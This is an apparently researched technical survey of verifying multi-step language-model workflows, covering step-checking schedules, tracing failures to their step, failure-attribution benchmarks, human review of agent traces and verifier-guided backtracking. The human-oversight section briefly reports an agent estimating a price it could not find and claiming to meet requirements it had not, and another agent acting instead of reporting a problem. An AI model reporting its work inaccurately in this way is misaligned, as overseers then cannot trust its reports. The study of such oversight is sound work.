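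Checking more steps can make results worse when the verifier is weak. On 202 of the bugs, the agent alone fixed 68.5%. With one version of the verifier, it fixed 72.3% when the verifier compared alternatives at 0.5% of steps, but only 67.2% when it did so at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because the verifier had learned from clearly different actions, while the alternatives from a single agent often differ only slightly.

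#### One check before accepting the work

A single check at the end can work well if the verifier can examine everything the agent did. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 designs on seven coding models, using tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified. Some designs reminded the agent to check its work as it went, some made it check again when it tried to finish, and some sent the finished work to a separate, low-cost critic. The critic could inspect the files and run its own tests, and the agent then made repairs.

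On Terminal-Bench, reminders raised average accuracy by 3.5 to 5.4 points, self-checks at the end by 0.7 to 6.0 points, and the critic by 5.9 to 9.5 points. The critic added 13–25% to the cost, while the self-checks that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish added 60–76%. On SWE-Bench Verified, the critic raised accuracy by 3.9 to 6.6 points and added up to 4% to the cost. The study used small sets of tasks, including 31 from Terminal-Bench, so the exact ranking of similar designs is uncertain.

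In one task, the critic found that the agent's program missed dates that came before the IP address, and the agent fixed it. In another, it correctly reported that cancelled processes were not cleaning up after themselves, but the check came too late for the agent to finish the repair within the run's 45-minute limit.

In the filing workflow, one check at the end could catch errors from any step if the critic can open the filings, but the critic may have to repeat much of the extraction.

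### How often to check one chain of reasoning

A single workflow step may contain a long chain of reasoning, so the same problem arises on a smaller scale. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, studied how often a step scorer should check such a chain. They count each passage between blank lines as a reasoning step.

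Their method keeps several partial solutions at once. In each round, the scorer rates the candidates and keeps the best few. The model extends each of these by g − 1 steps without checking them, then writes several alternatives for the next step, which become the new candidates. When g is 1, the scorer checks every step, as in beam search (explained in the section on search). When g equals the length of the whole solution, the method becomes best-of-N selection.

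If a solution has L steps and the method keeps B₁ partial solutions with B₂ alternatives for each, it needs about

B₁ × B₂ × L/g checks and B₁ × (g − 1 + B₂) × L/g generated steps.

With four partial solutions, four alternatives for each, and 12 steps, checking every step takes 192 checks and 192 generated steps. Checking every third step takes 64 checks and 96 generated steps. Less frequent checking reduces generation as well as scoring because the model writes several alternatives only at the steps that are checked.

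Many of the frequent checks added little. More than half of the score changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the scoring range. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a strong mathematics model for its size, checking every third step gave about 88% accuracy on 500 competition problems. Checking every step gave about 87.5% and took four times as much computing. The weaker Llama 3.2 3B did best with a check after every step.

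Chen and colleagues then chose the interval for each difficulty level using a separate set of 250 problems. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the intervals chosen for accuracy.

| Solutions per problem | Chosen interval | Every step | Only at the end | Computing saved against every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 90.1% | 87.0% | 87.6% | 49% |
| 128 | 90.1% | 89.3% | 87.4% | 49% |
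| 256 | 90.4% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 41% |

The largest gain over checking every step was 3.1 points. The paper also reports a gain of up to 3.6 points over checking only at the end, with over 52% less computation, but that result used intervals between checks that were chosen on the test problems. With intervals chosen in advance, that gain was at most 3.2 points.

The evidence on whether harder problems need more frequent checks is mixed. In the competition set, the hardest problems often needed a check after every step or every second step to maintain accuracy, especially on small budgets. On the harder AIME problems, however, less frequent checks often did better when the budget was medium or large. Chen and colleagues suggest that exploring more approaches helps more on those problems, or that the scorer is less reliable on their individual steps.

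The best interval between checks also depends on the quality of the scorer. With a large compute budget, a 7-billion-parameter scorer that checked every second step did better than a 1.5-billion-parameter one that checked every step. With a small budget, the larger scorer used too much of the compute and did worse.

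## Checking the final result and tracing a failure back to its step

The least frequent schedule checks a workflow once, after its last step, by testing the result against an end-to-end assertion. In the filing job, the assertion might be that the total agrees with a figure from a financial data service. The search for a faulty step begins only if the assertion fails.

This design ignores mistakes that later steps repair. If the model misreads company A's revenue in step 3 and corrects it in step 6, a check on step 3 would trigger a retry, whereas the final assertion passes because the total is correct. However, the final check comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, such as a payment.

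### What the design costs

When each step is right 95% of the time, about 40% of first runs of the ten-step job fail. Every run needs one assertion on the final result, and a failed run needs at most four more checks to find the first error by binary search (explained below). The average is therefore at most 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6 checks per first run, compared with at least ten when every step is checked.

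A failed run also has to repeat the faulty step and everything after it. A step with error rate q fails q/(1 − q) times on average before it succeeds, or 0.053 times here. Each failure at step j means running 11 − j steps again. Over all ten steps, the reruns add an average of 55 × 0.053, or 2.9 steps. The table covers the job until its result is right, assuming that every check is perfect and every retry is independent of earlier attempts.

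| Design | Steps run | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Check after every step | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Assertion, then binary search on failure | 12.9 | At most 3.6 |

If a check takes as much work as a step, the assertion design takes 16.5 units of work and checking every step takes 21. If checks take almost no work, checking every step takes less work overall because no step ever builds on a wrong output. The two designs take the same amount of work when a check takes about a third as much as a step.

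Few assertions catch every error. The factor-of-three rule described earlier, for example, misses the $215 million total. If each wrong total has a 60% chance of failing the assertion, the job ends with a correct result only 81% of the time, even with perfect searches and repairs. In the other 19%, a wrong total passes the assertion, so the search never starts. If the chance of failing is 80%, the result is correct 90% of the time, about the same as with verifier blocks that catch 80% of errors.

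### Searching the trace

When an assertion fails in DSPy, the pipeline returns to a step that the developer chose in advance. If nobody knows which step is likely to fail, the workflow has to search for the step that caused the failure.

The simplest method is to scan forward, checking the steps in order until the verifier rejects one. In a failed run of the filing job, this takes about five checks on average. But false alarms do more harm here than in a verifier block, where they only cause an unnecessary retry. Suppose the error is in step 7 and the verifier has the usual 80% catch rate and 10% false-rejection rate. The scan has to pass six correct steps, which happens 53% of the time, and then catch the error, so it names the right step only 43% of the time.

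#### Binary search

A binary search checks prefixes, meaning the run up to a given step. If the error is in step 7 of a ten-step run, the search first checks the work through step 5 and finds it correct, so the error must come later. Checks through step 8 and then step 7 both find a problem. The last check finds the work correct through step 6, so the error entered in step 7. A ten-step run takes at most four checks, and a 1,000-step run takes at most ten.

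Binary search loses most of its savings if each check has to reread the steps. In this example, the verifier would read steps 1 to 5, then 6 to 8, then 6 and 7, then 6 again, for a total of 11 step readings. Binary search saves work when the verifier can test a short summary of the steps so far, such as the current list of figures or the state of a database.

The method also assumes that once a prefix is wrong, every longer prefix is wrong too. The earlier run with two errors breaks this assumption. Step 6 repairs the mistake from step 3 and step 7 introduces another, so the work is wrong after steps 3, 4 and 5, correct after step 6, and wrong again from step 7. A binary search first checks the work after step 5, finds company A's wrong figure and moves to the first half of the run. It identifies step 3, but correcting step 3 would leave the total at $45,180 million.

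One wrong verdict can also send the search into the wrong half. If each of four checks is 90% reliable and their mistakes are independent, all four are right only 66% of the time (0.9 to the fourth power). Taking the majority of three verdicts at each point raises this to 89% but takes 12 checks, more than a complete scan needs.

#### Binary search with sampled endings

OmegaPRM uses binary search to label training data for step scorers. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. Like Math-Shepherd, it has a model finish a partial solution several times and compares the results with the known answer. The search moves to the later half of the solution if at least one ending is right, and to the earlier half otherwise. With eight endings per test, a ten-step solution needs at most 32 endings instead of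 the 80 needed to test every step. OmegaPRM also stores the partial solutions in a tree so later searches can reuse them.

This test handles repaired errors better because it checks whether the model can still succeed, rather than whether everything so far is right. In the run with two errors, some endings from step 5 would correct company A's figure and reach the right total, so the search would move on towards step 7. But as with Math-Shepherd's labels, all eight endings can fail by chance from a prefix that was still recoverable, which sends the search into the wrong half. The method also needs a known answer. A live workflow would have to use its assertion instead, and a wrong ending that passed a weak assertion could mislead the search.

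### Following a wrong claim back to its source

A wrong figure in a report usually depends on only a few earlier outputs, so a search for the error can follow those dependencies instead of covering the whole trace. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) applies this idea to text that a model writes from source documents in several stages. It represents the process as a graph in which each node is a piece of text, connected by arrows to the texts that the model used to write it.

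VeriTrail first splits the final output into factual claims. For each claim, it searches the texts used directly to produce the final output, selects the sentences that bear on the claim, and checks whether they support it. If they do, it moves back to the sources of the texts that supplied those sentences. If they don't, it moves back to the sources of all the texts it has just checked, in case it missed evidence. It stops when it reaches the original documents, or earlier after a set number of unsupported verdicts in a row.

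For example, VeriTrail might check the claim that combined revenue was $215 million. The three extracted figures, $110 million, $45 million and $60 million, support it. VeriTrail then checks the filings, where the column for the requested year gives company A's revenue as $120 million, so the claim is no longer supported. The last texts that supported the claim came from the extraction steps, so VeriTrail names extraction as the stage where the error probably entered. If no earlier text supports a claim, VeriTrail names the final step instead.

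The researchers tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles. When one unsupported verdict was enough to stop the search, VeriTrail caught 87% of unsupported claims about the books and 90% of those about the news, but it also flagged 17% and 24% of supported claims. When the search stopped only after three in a row, it caught 71% and 56% of unsupported claims and flagged 4% and 3% of supported ones.

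The search visited few texts when the graph was large. Even with three verdicts required, it checked 1% of the nodes on average for the news articles, compared with 47% for the books. With GPT-4o and a single verdict, checking each claim cost about $0.90 for the books and $1.22 for the news. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the costs were $0.09 and $0.14.

VeriTrail traced 32% of the unsupported claims it caught in the book summaries to the final stage, and the rest to earlier stages. In the news answers, it traced 22% to the final stage. However, the human labels covered only whether each final claim was supported, so it is unknown how often VeriTrail identified the right stage, though different versions of VeriTrail traced errors to each stage in similar proportions.

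### How well models find the faulty step

An early study, *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023), tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. Models had to find the first mistake in short reasoning traces, on tasks such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic. GPT-4 did best, but was right only about half the time. When told where the mistake was, a model could often correct the answer by rewriting that step and continuing from there. Those models are now very old, but agent runs are also much longer and messier than the traces studied.

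The usual test for agent runs is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which Zhang and colleagues had experts mark the decisive error. The runs come from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled the team of agents for 126 of the runs, which average nine steps. The other 58 runs come from one hand-built system and average 51 steps. The agents used GPT-4o, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes, so their mistakes may differ from those of late-2026 models.

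Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a model to find the error:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole trace and names a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the trace in order and stops when it detects an error.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the trace contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half.

The best result for naming the responsible agent was 53.5%, but the best for naming the exact step was only 14.2%.

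#### RAFFLES

*RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) has one model challenge another's choice of step. A judge proposes a step and argues separately that it is wrong, that it is the earliest serious error, and that correcting it would have made the run succeed. Three evaluators each examine one of these arguments and give it a confidence score from 0 to 100. A rule in code gives a fourth score for whether the proposed step matches the trace. If the scores total more than 350, the search ends. Otherwise the judge reads the criticism and tries again. The judge can also conclude that the run contains no decisive error, which is useful when an assertion has rejected a correct result.

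The table shows how often each method named the exact step, with up to two rounds of revision for RAFFLES.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B, short runs | Llama 3.3 70B, long runs | Claude Sonnet 4, short runs | Claude Sonnet 4, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 19.1% | 6.9% | 29.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 6.4% | 3.5% | 30.2% | 12.1% |
| Binary search | 4.8% | 10.3% | 33.3% | 20.7% |
| RAFFLES | 43.7% | 20.7% | 51.6% | 22.4% |

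On long runs, binary search did better than the other two simple prompts, and with Claude it almost matched RAFFLES. Allowing up to five rounds raised RAFFLES's score on these runs to 27.6% with Claude. RAFFLES cost about $0.12 and took 16 seconds for a nine-step trace, while a manual check can take tens of minutes.

RAFFLES's advantage on long runs shrinks if an approximate location is enough. With Llama, its answer was within five steps of the labelled step 48% of the time, compared with 45% for reading the whole trace at once. RAFFLES seems to be better at choosing among nearby steps than at finding the right part of a long trace.

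RAFFLES did much better at finding the first error in written mathematics. On 83 flawed solutions to competition problems, Zhu and colleagues report that Claude's accuracy rose from 74% with an ordinary prompt to 85% with RAFFLES. In this test the model only has to find the first wrong step, so it doesn't have to predict what would have happened after a correction.

#### FALAT's typed dependencies

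*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines a search of the whole trace with links between steps. A model first writes down how the task should go, using the instructions and the failed answer. It doesn't use the steps in between, because the agents' mistaken reasoning might make a wrong step look normal. The system then summarizes the trace at two levels of detail, picks out suspicious steps, and labels how each one relates to the later ones.

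In the run with two errors, FALAT would label step 6 a "correction" of step 3 and drop step 3 from its list of suspects. Step 7 introduces a new problem, so FALAT would label it an "error shift" and keep it on the list. Step 8 adds up the figures correctly but uses the wrong one from step 7, so FALAT would label it a "follow-up" and trace the error back to step 7. Other labels mark steps that repeat earlier work, have no influence on a later step, or lead to a dead end.

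FALAT keeps at most three suspect steps. For each one, a model judges whether the step introduced the error and whether correcting that step would have produced the expected answer. FALAT then compares the chosen step with the steps up to two places before and after it, in case the first choice was only a plausible step near the one that caused the error.

The best versions of FALAT identified the exact failing step in 46.0% of short runs and 29.1% of long ones. CHIEF, an earlier method that also traces errors through a graph, reached at most 37.3% and 17.0% with the same three models. FALAT came within five steps of the labeled step in 43–53% of long runs, depending on the model. With GPT-5.4 mini, removing the dependency labels lowered accuracy on short runs from 42.0% to 37.3%, while removing the layered summaries lowered it to 31.7%.

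All of these steps, including predicting what a correction would do, rely on a model's judgement. Rafi and colleagues also acknowledge that FALAT can miss links between distant steps because it summarizes the trace in separate windows.

#### Newer tests and doubtful labels

In later work, finding the step that caused a failure is still harder than finding the agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that every method it tested was much less accurate on steps than on agents. In *DeFA* (2026), three models that read the runs step by step found the exact step 22–27% of the time and came within three steps about 60% of the time. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a 7-billion-parameter model, many predictions for the long runs were more than 30 steps off.

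Part of the problem is the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had made several attempts with different plans, each with its own mistakes. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, one agent told another to click a control that didn't exist, and the second clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

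A chat version of GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, and GPT-4o agreed in 44% and 24%. These groups are small, but the results suggest that a low score on Who&When partly reflects disagreement about the right answer. Changing the prompt to number the steps and include a short version of the human annotators' instructions also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the long runs from 6% to 24%.

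Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by creating the errors themselves. Who&When Pro, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, contains 12,326 runs that originally succeeded. Its creators inserted an error into each one and kept the run only if it then failed. Sherlock similarly inserts faults to measure which steps are vulnerable. This method gives a known cause for every failure, but inserted errors may be easier to recognize than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found giveaway cues in Who&When Pro. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted and natural errors, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1. The classifier did better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones, so a different mix would have put one ahead of the other.

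*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses natural failures from newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Three leading models first suggested which step was at fault, and then people marked the earliest step that directly caused each failure. The annotators did not have to rerun the workflows, so these labels are also predictions about what correcting the step would have done. The models' suggestions may have biased the labels towards steps that models tend to pick.

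### Replaying a run with one step corrected

A workflow can test a prediction about which step caused a failure by correcting that step and running the rest again. DoVer, built by Ma and colleagues, does this for multi-agent systems. It divides the trace into trials, each beginning with a new plan. In each trial, a model picks out a likely faulty step and writes a correction to either the plan or an instruction to another agent. DoVer then restores the state saved just before that step, applies the correction and lets the agents continue.

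With agents built on Microsoft's Magentic-One framework, DoVer turned 18% of failures into successes on AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, and 28% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. With a different agent framework, it repaired 49% of failures on GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems. On AssistantBench and GAIA, the replays confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the proposed explanations and left the rest unresolved. DoVer changes only messages and plans, so it can't directly repair an agent that lacks a necessary skill, such as searching within a web page.

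A successful replay can be misleading if the model's outputs vary. Suppose the unit error in step 7 of the filing job was a random slip. Replaying steps 7 to 10 without a correction would succeed 81% of the time (0.95 to the fourth power). A successful replay after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction fixed the error.

A better test runs steps 8 to 10 several times with the original output of step 7 and several times with the corrected one. If step 7 caused the failure, the total will be wrong in the first group unless a later step repairs the error, and right about 86% of the time in the second group. Three runs of each version take 18 steps, almost as many as two complete jobs, so this test makes more sense for a workflow that will run many times than for a single report.

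Replay also needs a complete copy of the state at each point where the workflow might restart. For the filing workflow, this means the text of the filings and the figures so far. For an agent using a browser, it includes the open pages and the browsing history. A website may also have changed since the first run.

### When two errors share the blame

Replay also exposes the limits of the idea of a single decisive error. Three filing runs can each contain two mistakes and respond differently to correction:

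| Mistakes in the run | Correct only the first | Correct only the second | Correct both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's figure, later repaired, and company B's unit | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Company B's figure and company C's figure | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Company A's figure, and a later check that should have caught it | Right | Right | Right |

The table assumes that the other mistake stays in place unless someone corrects it.

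In the second run, either mistake is enough to spoil the total, so there is no decisive error. A test that corrects one step at a time would identify neither step as the cause, although both are wrong. Under Zhu and colleagues' definitions, each would count as a "trivial" fault, because correcting it alone does not change the outcome. Rafi and colleagues' definition handles this case better because it is based on the smallest set of steps whose correction would save the run, which here contains both extractions. In practice, though, they focus on single steps, and they warn that FALAT may be less precise when errors interact.

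The third run fails only because the model makes two mistakes. It reads last year's column in step 3, and when it returns to the table in step 6, it doesn't look at the heading. Correcting either step would have made the total right, so both are decisive. The usual rule is to choose the earliest decisive step, which here is step 3. But a developer might gain more from improving step 6, since a better check there could also catch misreadings of the other companies' figures.

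Cases like the third are common enough to matter. Ma and colleagues found that several corrections could each repair the same failure, so they judge DoVer by the runs it repairs rather than by agreement with labels. *DeFA* notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), people mark every step that contributed to a failure instead of assigning a single label.

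A workflow that only needs a correct result doesn't have to identify the decisive error. It can correct the first error it finds, rerun every later step and apply the assertion again. If the total is still wrong, it searches again. In the second run, this procedure corrects company B's figure and has the model try company C's again. Finding the decisive error matters more when a developer wants to know which part of the system to improve.

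### Where to restart

Rerunning from a given step also repeats every later step, so the restart point doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is no later than the error. If a model attributes the failure to step 7 but the mistake was in step 5, restarting at step 7 keeps the mistake. Restarting at step 4 would redo step 5, but it would run three more steps than restarting at step 7.

*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses early restarts in training. It trains one model to solve problems and another to comment on each step of a solution. When a solution fails, the second model's comments identify the first wrong step. The solver then restarts from that step with the criticism in its prompt. It also restarts from every earlier step, because the comments may point to the wrong place, or an acceptable earlier choice may have led to difficulty later. Training rewards only restarts that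 reach the right final answer, so advice that never leads to a right answer has no effect on the solver.

The researchers compared several versions on 500 competition problems. The first row shows ordinary training on final answers, without restarts. The last column shows how often a restart turned a failed attempt into a correct one.

| Restart from | Written criticism | Problems solved after training | Failed attempts corrected |
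|---|---|---|---|
| No restarts | No | 74.6% | – |
| First wrong step only | No | 74.8% | 1.2% |
| First wrong step only | Yes | 78.5% | 3.4% |
| Every step up to the first wrong one | No | 79.1% | 3.8% |
| Every step up to the first wrong one | Yes | 84.6% | 6.8% |

Restarting only from the first wrong step, without criticism, barely helped. Adding earlier restarts helped about as much as adding criticism, and doing both helped most. More restart points also produce more attempts from each failed solution, which may explain some of the gain.

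The commenting model was often wrong about the location, though its accuracy, as judged by GPT-5, rose from 8% to 68% during training. The solvers had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the study measured their ability after training, not the repair of a live workflow. Still, the same reason for restarting a little early applies to a workflow that locates errors as unreliably, especially when the extra steps take little time or compute.

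### When a person reads the trace

Sometimes a workflow has no usable assertion, and a person has to decide whether the result is right. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how well people do this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser.

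In the first study, participants could watch the agent, read its trace and change its plan. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

In the second study, participants judged finished runs using three kinds of summary. They detected 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a written summary that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Judging took longest with the list. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The three summaries were tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

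The final study compared the standard trace with a new display that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence in the trace. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the standard trace. They judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the standard trace, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published figures imply that they rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display.

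The new display did make people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the standard trace. The study is too small to measure these effects precisely, but the annotations are a possible cause. The researchers wrote them by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick if the agent reported meeting it, even when it hadn't. Sun and colleagues' Agent-as-a-Verifier avoids this by not counting the agent's summary as evidence.

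Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. For the filing job, a more useful display would show the column heading and unit from the original table beside each figure.

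## Search that backtracks while the answer is being built

If a verifier can judge unfinished work, a workflow can abandon a bad start, return to an earlier step, and try another continuation before it finishes the answer.

### Partial answers as a tree

The possible partial answers form a tree. Its root is the empty answer, each node's children extend it by one token or one step, and the leaves are complete answers. In the filing workflow, the node where the model has found company A's revenue page might have two children, one where the model reads the revenue as $120 million and one where it reads $110 million. An ordinary run follows one path from the root to a leaf without backtracking.

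Search methods differ in what they remember and which choices they can undo:

| Method | What it keeps | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N complete answers | Nothing; it only picks one of them |
| Step-by-step selection | One partial answer | Nothing, once it has chosen a step |
| Beam search | The W best partial answers | A choice whose alternative is still among the W |
| Tree search | Every node visited so far, with scores | Any earlier choice |
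| Backtracking | One partial answer | Its most recent steps |

Beam search extends each of its W partial answers in several ways, scores the results and keeps the best W. With W = 2 and three extensions of each, it permanently drops four of the six candidates. If the step scorer rates figures from last year's column slightly higher, the correct reading of $120 million may be among those dropped.

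Beam search can go wrong even when its scores are accurate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, shown here for answers of 20 binary digits. An answer that starts with 1 always earns a reward of 1/512. An answer that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. Random digits meet that condition once in 1,024 tries on average, so the average reward after a 0 is half the reward after a 1. Beam search guided by these averages ends up with only answers that start with 1, even if it keeps 512 partial answers at a time. Picking answers at random in proportion to their reward would earn a reward of 1 a third of the time.

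The score also has to measure progress. In one example from *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), beam search on step scores kept choosing steps that were correct but didn't bring the solution closer. It repeatedly expanded the same formula and never reached the necessary argument about prime numbers. A score that estimates the chance of eventual success, like the labels in Math-Shepherd, suits search better than one that measures only correctness.

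Tree search keeps the branches that beam search discards. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFlex*, explain that in most versions a language model proposes and scores the continuations, while a fixed procedure decides which node to expand next. Tree of Thoughts explores either breadth-first, one level at a time, or depth-first, following one branch until it fails. Language Agent Tree Search uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats the four phases listed in *ML-Tool-Bench* (2025):

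1. **Selection:** walk down the tree to a promising node.
2. **Expansion:** add a new child to it.
3. **Simulation:** continue from the child to see how well it turns out.
4. **Backpropagation:** use the result to update the scores of all the nodes on the path.

A common selection rule adds a bonus for nodes with few visits. Each child's priority is its average result plus √(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the parent and n the number of visits to the child. Suppose the search has read company A's revenue from the income statement three times, with an average result of 0.6, and from a summary table once, with a result of 0.5. The priorities are 1.28 and 1.68, so the search tries the summary table next.

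### How much work a check on partial answers can save

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, compare generation with and without a verifier that checks the answer as it is being built. In their simplest example, a generator writes D random binary digits, and only all zeros is acceptable. If the verifier can judge only complete answers, the generator needs 2^D attempts on average, each taking D calls. It needs an average of only two calls per digit when a perfect verifier judges each one as it appears. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls against 40.

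Long workflows benefit in the same way. A 100-step job with 95% accuracy per step succeeds about once in 169 runs, so repeating whole runs until one succeeds takes about 16,900 steps on average. Repeating only the failed steps takes about 105, if the checks are perfect. For the ten-step filing job the saving is small, about 10.5 steps instead of 16.7.

Some of the saving may just be work moved into the verifier. Botta and colleagues prove that some generation tasks are intractable without a verifier for partial answers. One such task is to choose numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. A complete choice is easy to check by addition, but a perfect verifier for partial choices would have to determine whether the remaining numbers can make up the difference, which is just as hard as the original problem. In practice, the verifier is usually a trained model that makes mistakes.

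Even a perfect verifier can change how often each acceptable answer appears. Suppose a generator writes three digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an answer is acceptable if it contains at least one 0. The prefix 11 passes the check because a 0 could still follow, but the verifier then rejects a 1, so the last digit must be 0. The answer 110 therefore appears 25% of the time, and each of the other six acceptable answers appears 12.5% of the time. Resampling complete answers until one passes would make all seven equally likely. This matters when a user wants a varied set of outputs, such as test cases for a program.

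### A simple rule for going back

Rewriting only the rejected token may not help, because the mistake may be earlier. Botta and colleagues therefore have the system remove the last B tokens (the stride) when the verifier rejects the text so far. The system replaces them with the model's most likely tokens and then resumes sampling. It can backtrack at most Q times (the quota).

The first test of the rule used strings of round and square brackets that must close in the right order. A small language model trained on 32-character strings received prompts with an unusual mix of brackets. From partial strings where the model had gone wrong before, ordinary sampling produced a correct ending 33.1% of the time. Making the model go back four tokens first raised this to 59.1%, and going back eight raised it to 79.0%. When a small trained verifier decided when to go back, with a quota of four and a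 stride of six, the success rate was 92.1%. These starting points were unusually hard, however, and on 10,000 new prompts, a quota and stride of four cut errors from 240 to 179.

In a more realistic test, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote test cases for a Python function that adds an item to a list. The table shows distinct correct test cases as a share of the 800 requested.

| Method | Distinct correct test cases |
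|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 66.0% |
| Choosing the better of two candidates for each line | 68.4% |
| Choosing the best of eight candidates for each line | 55.9% |
| Going back at random | 66.3% |
| Going back when the trained verifier objects | 71.4% |
| Going back when an exact verifier objects | 71.9% |

Backtracking at random was no better than ordinary sampling, so the benefit depends on the verifier's verdicts. The trained verifier did almost as well as the exact one, which suggests that CodeLlama's own ability was the main limit. The gain over ordinary sampling is uncertain, however, because that figure has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points.

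When the system can backtrack only a few times, each false alarm uses up a chance to correct a real mistake. The trained verifier reached 71.4% when the system backtracked only if the verifier rated the text less than 10% likely to be correct, and 67.6% when the threshold was 50%.

### How small verifier errors accumulate

Fixed quotas and strides leave open when to backtrack and how far. Rohatgi and colleagues derive an answer from how a verifier's errors accumulate. They assume the verifier estimates a partial answer's value, which in the simplest case is the chance that the model's completion of it will be acceptable.

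In the three-letter example, the model writes H letters, each a, b or c with equal probability, and an answer is acceptable if it contains no c. Each remaining letter avoids c with probability 2/3, so a partial answer of h letters without a c has the value (2/3)^(H−h), which is the probability that the finished answer will be acceptable. Any partial answer that contains a c has a value of zero. The goal is to produce every acceptable answer equally often.

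With exact values, the system can reach this goal by choosing each letter with probability proportional to the model's probability times the value of the result. If the verifier overrates every partial answer ending in "a" by 10%, the system chooses "a" with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

For one letter, the bias hardly matters. Over 100 letters, the expected number of a's rises from 50 to about 52.4, which is well within ordinary variation. Over 10,000 letters, it rises from 5,000 to about 5,238, while ordinary variation is only about 50 either way.

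Total variation distance measures how far the output distribution has moved. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. Here it is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. Until it nears its maximum of 1, it grows roughly in proportion to ε√H, where ε is the verifier's relative error and H is the number of letters.

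Every output in this example is still acceptable, so the only harm is to the mix of answers. In another of their examples, the verifier's scores arrive one step late. The system should choose the digit 1 over 0 about 73% of the time, but it does so only half the time because the late score doesn't depend on the digit being chosen. The score is useful for judging the previous digit, but a system that can't go back can't use it. The filing workflow has the same problem when a column heading read in step 6 reveals a mistake in step 3.

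### VGB: going back at random

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, turns generation into a random walk that can move both down and up the tree. At each turn it stays where it is with probability one half, a technical device that helps the walk settle into a stable pattern. Otherwise it moves to a neighbouring node, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

- **Going back:** the verifier's score for the current node.
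- **Going on to a child:** the model's probability of that child, times the verifier's score for the child.

Take the three-letter example with length 3 and a 10% bias towards a. If the walk is at "a", the weights are as follows.

| Move | Weight | Probability if the walk moves |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the empty answer | 1.1 × (2/3)² ≈ 0.489 | 51% |
| On to "aa" | 1/3 × 1.1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.244 | 26% |
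| On to "ab" | 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.222 | 23% |
| On to "ac" | 0 | 0% |

Without the bias, the walk would go back exactly half the time. An accurate score for a node equals the average of its children's scores, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the weights for going back and going forward are equal.

The inflated score for "a" makes the walk enter "a" from the empty answer too readily and go back from "a" too readily, by the same factor of 1.1. Over a long walk these effects cancel. A complete answer has no children, and its score comes from the exact final check, so the share of time the walk spends at each complete answer depends only on the model's probability of writing that answer and on the final check. In the example, all eight strings of a's and b's become equally likely.

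#### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem assumes that every score for a partial answer lies within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, and that the final check on complete answers is exact. The algorithm then needs about

H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ)

turns, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. At that point, the walk is at a complete answer with probability at least 1/[8(1 + ε)H]. The distribution of these complete answers is within a total variation distance δ of the target.

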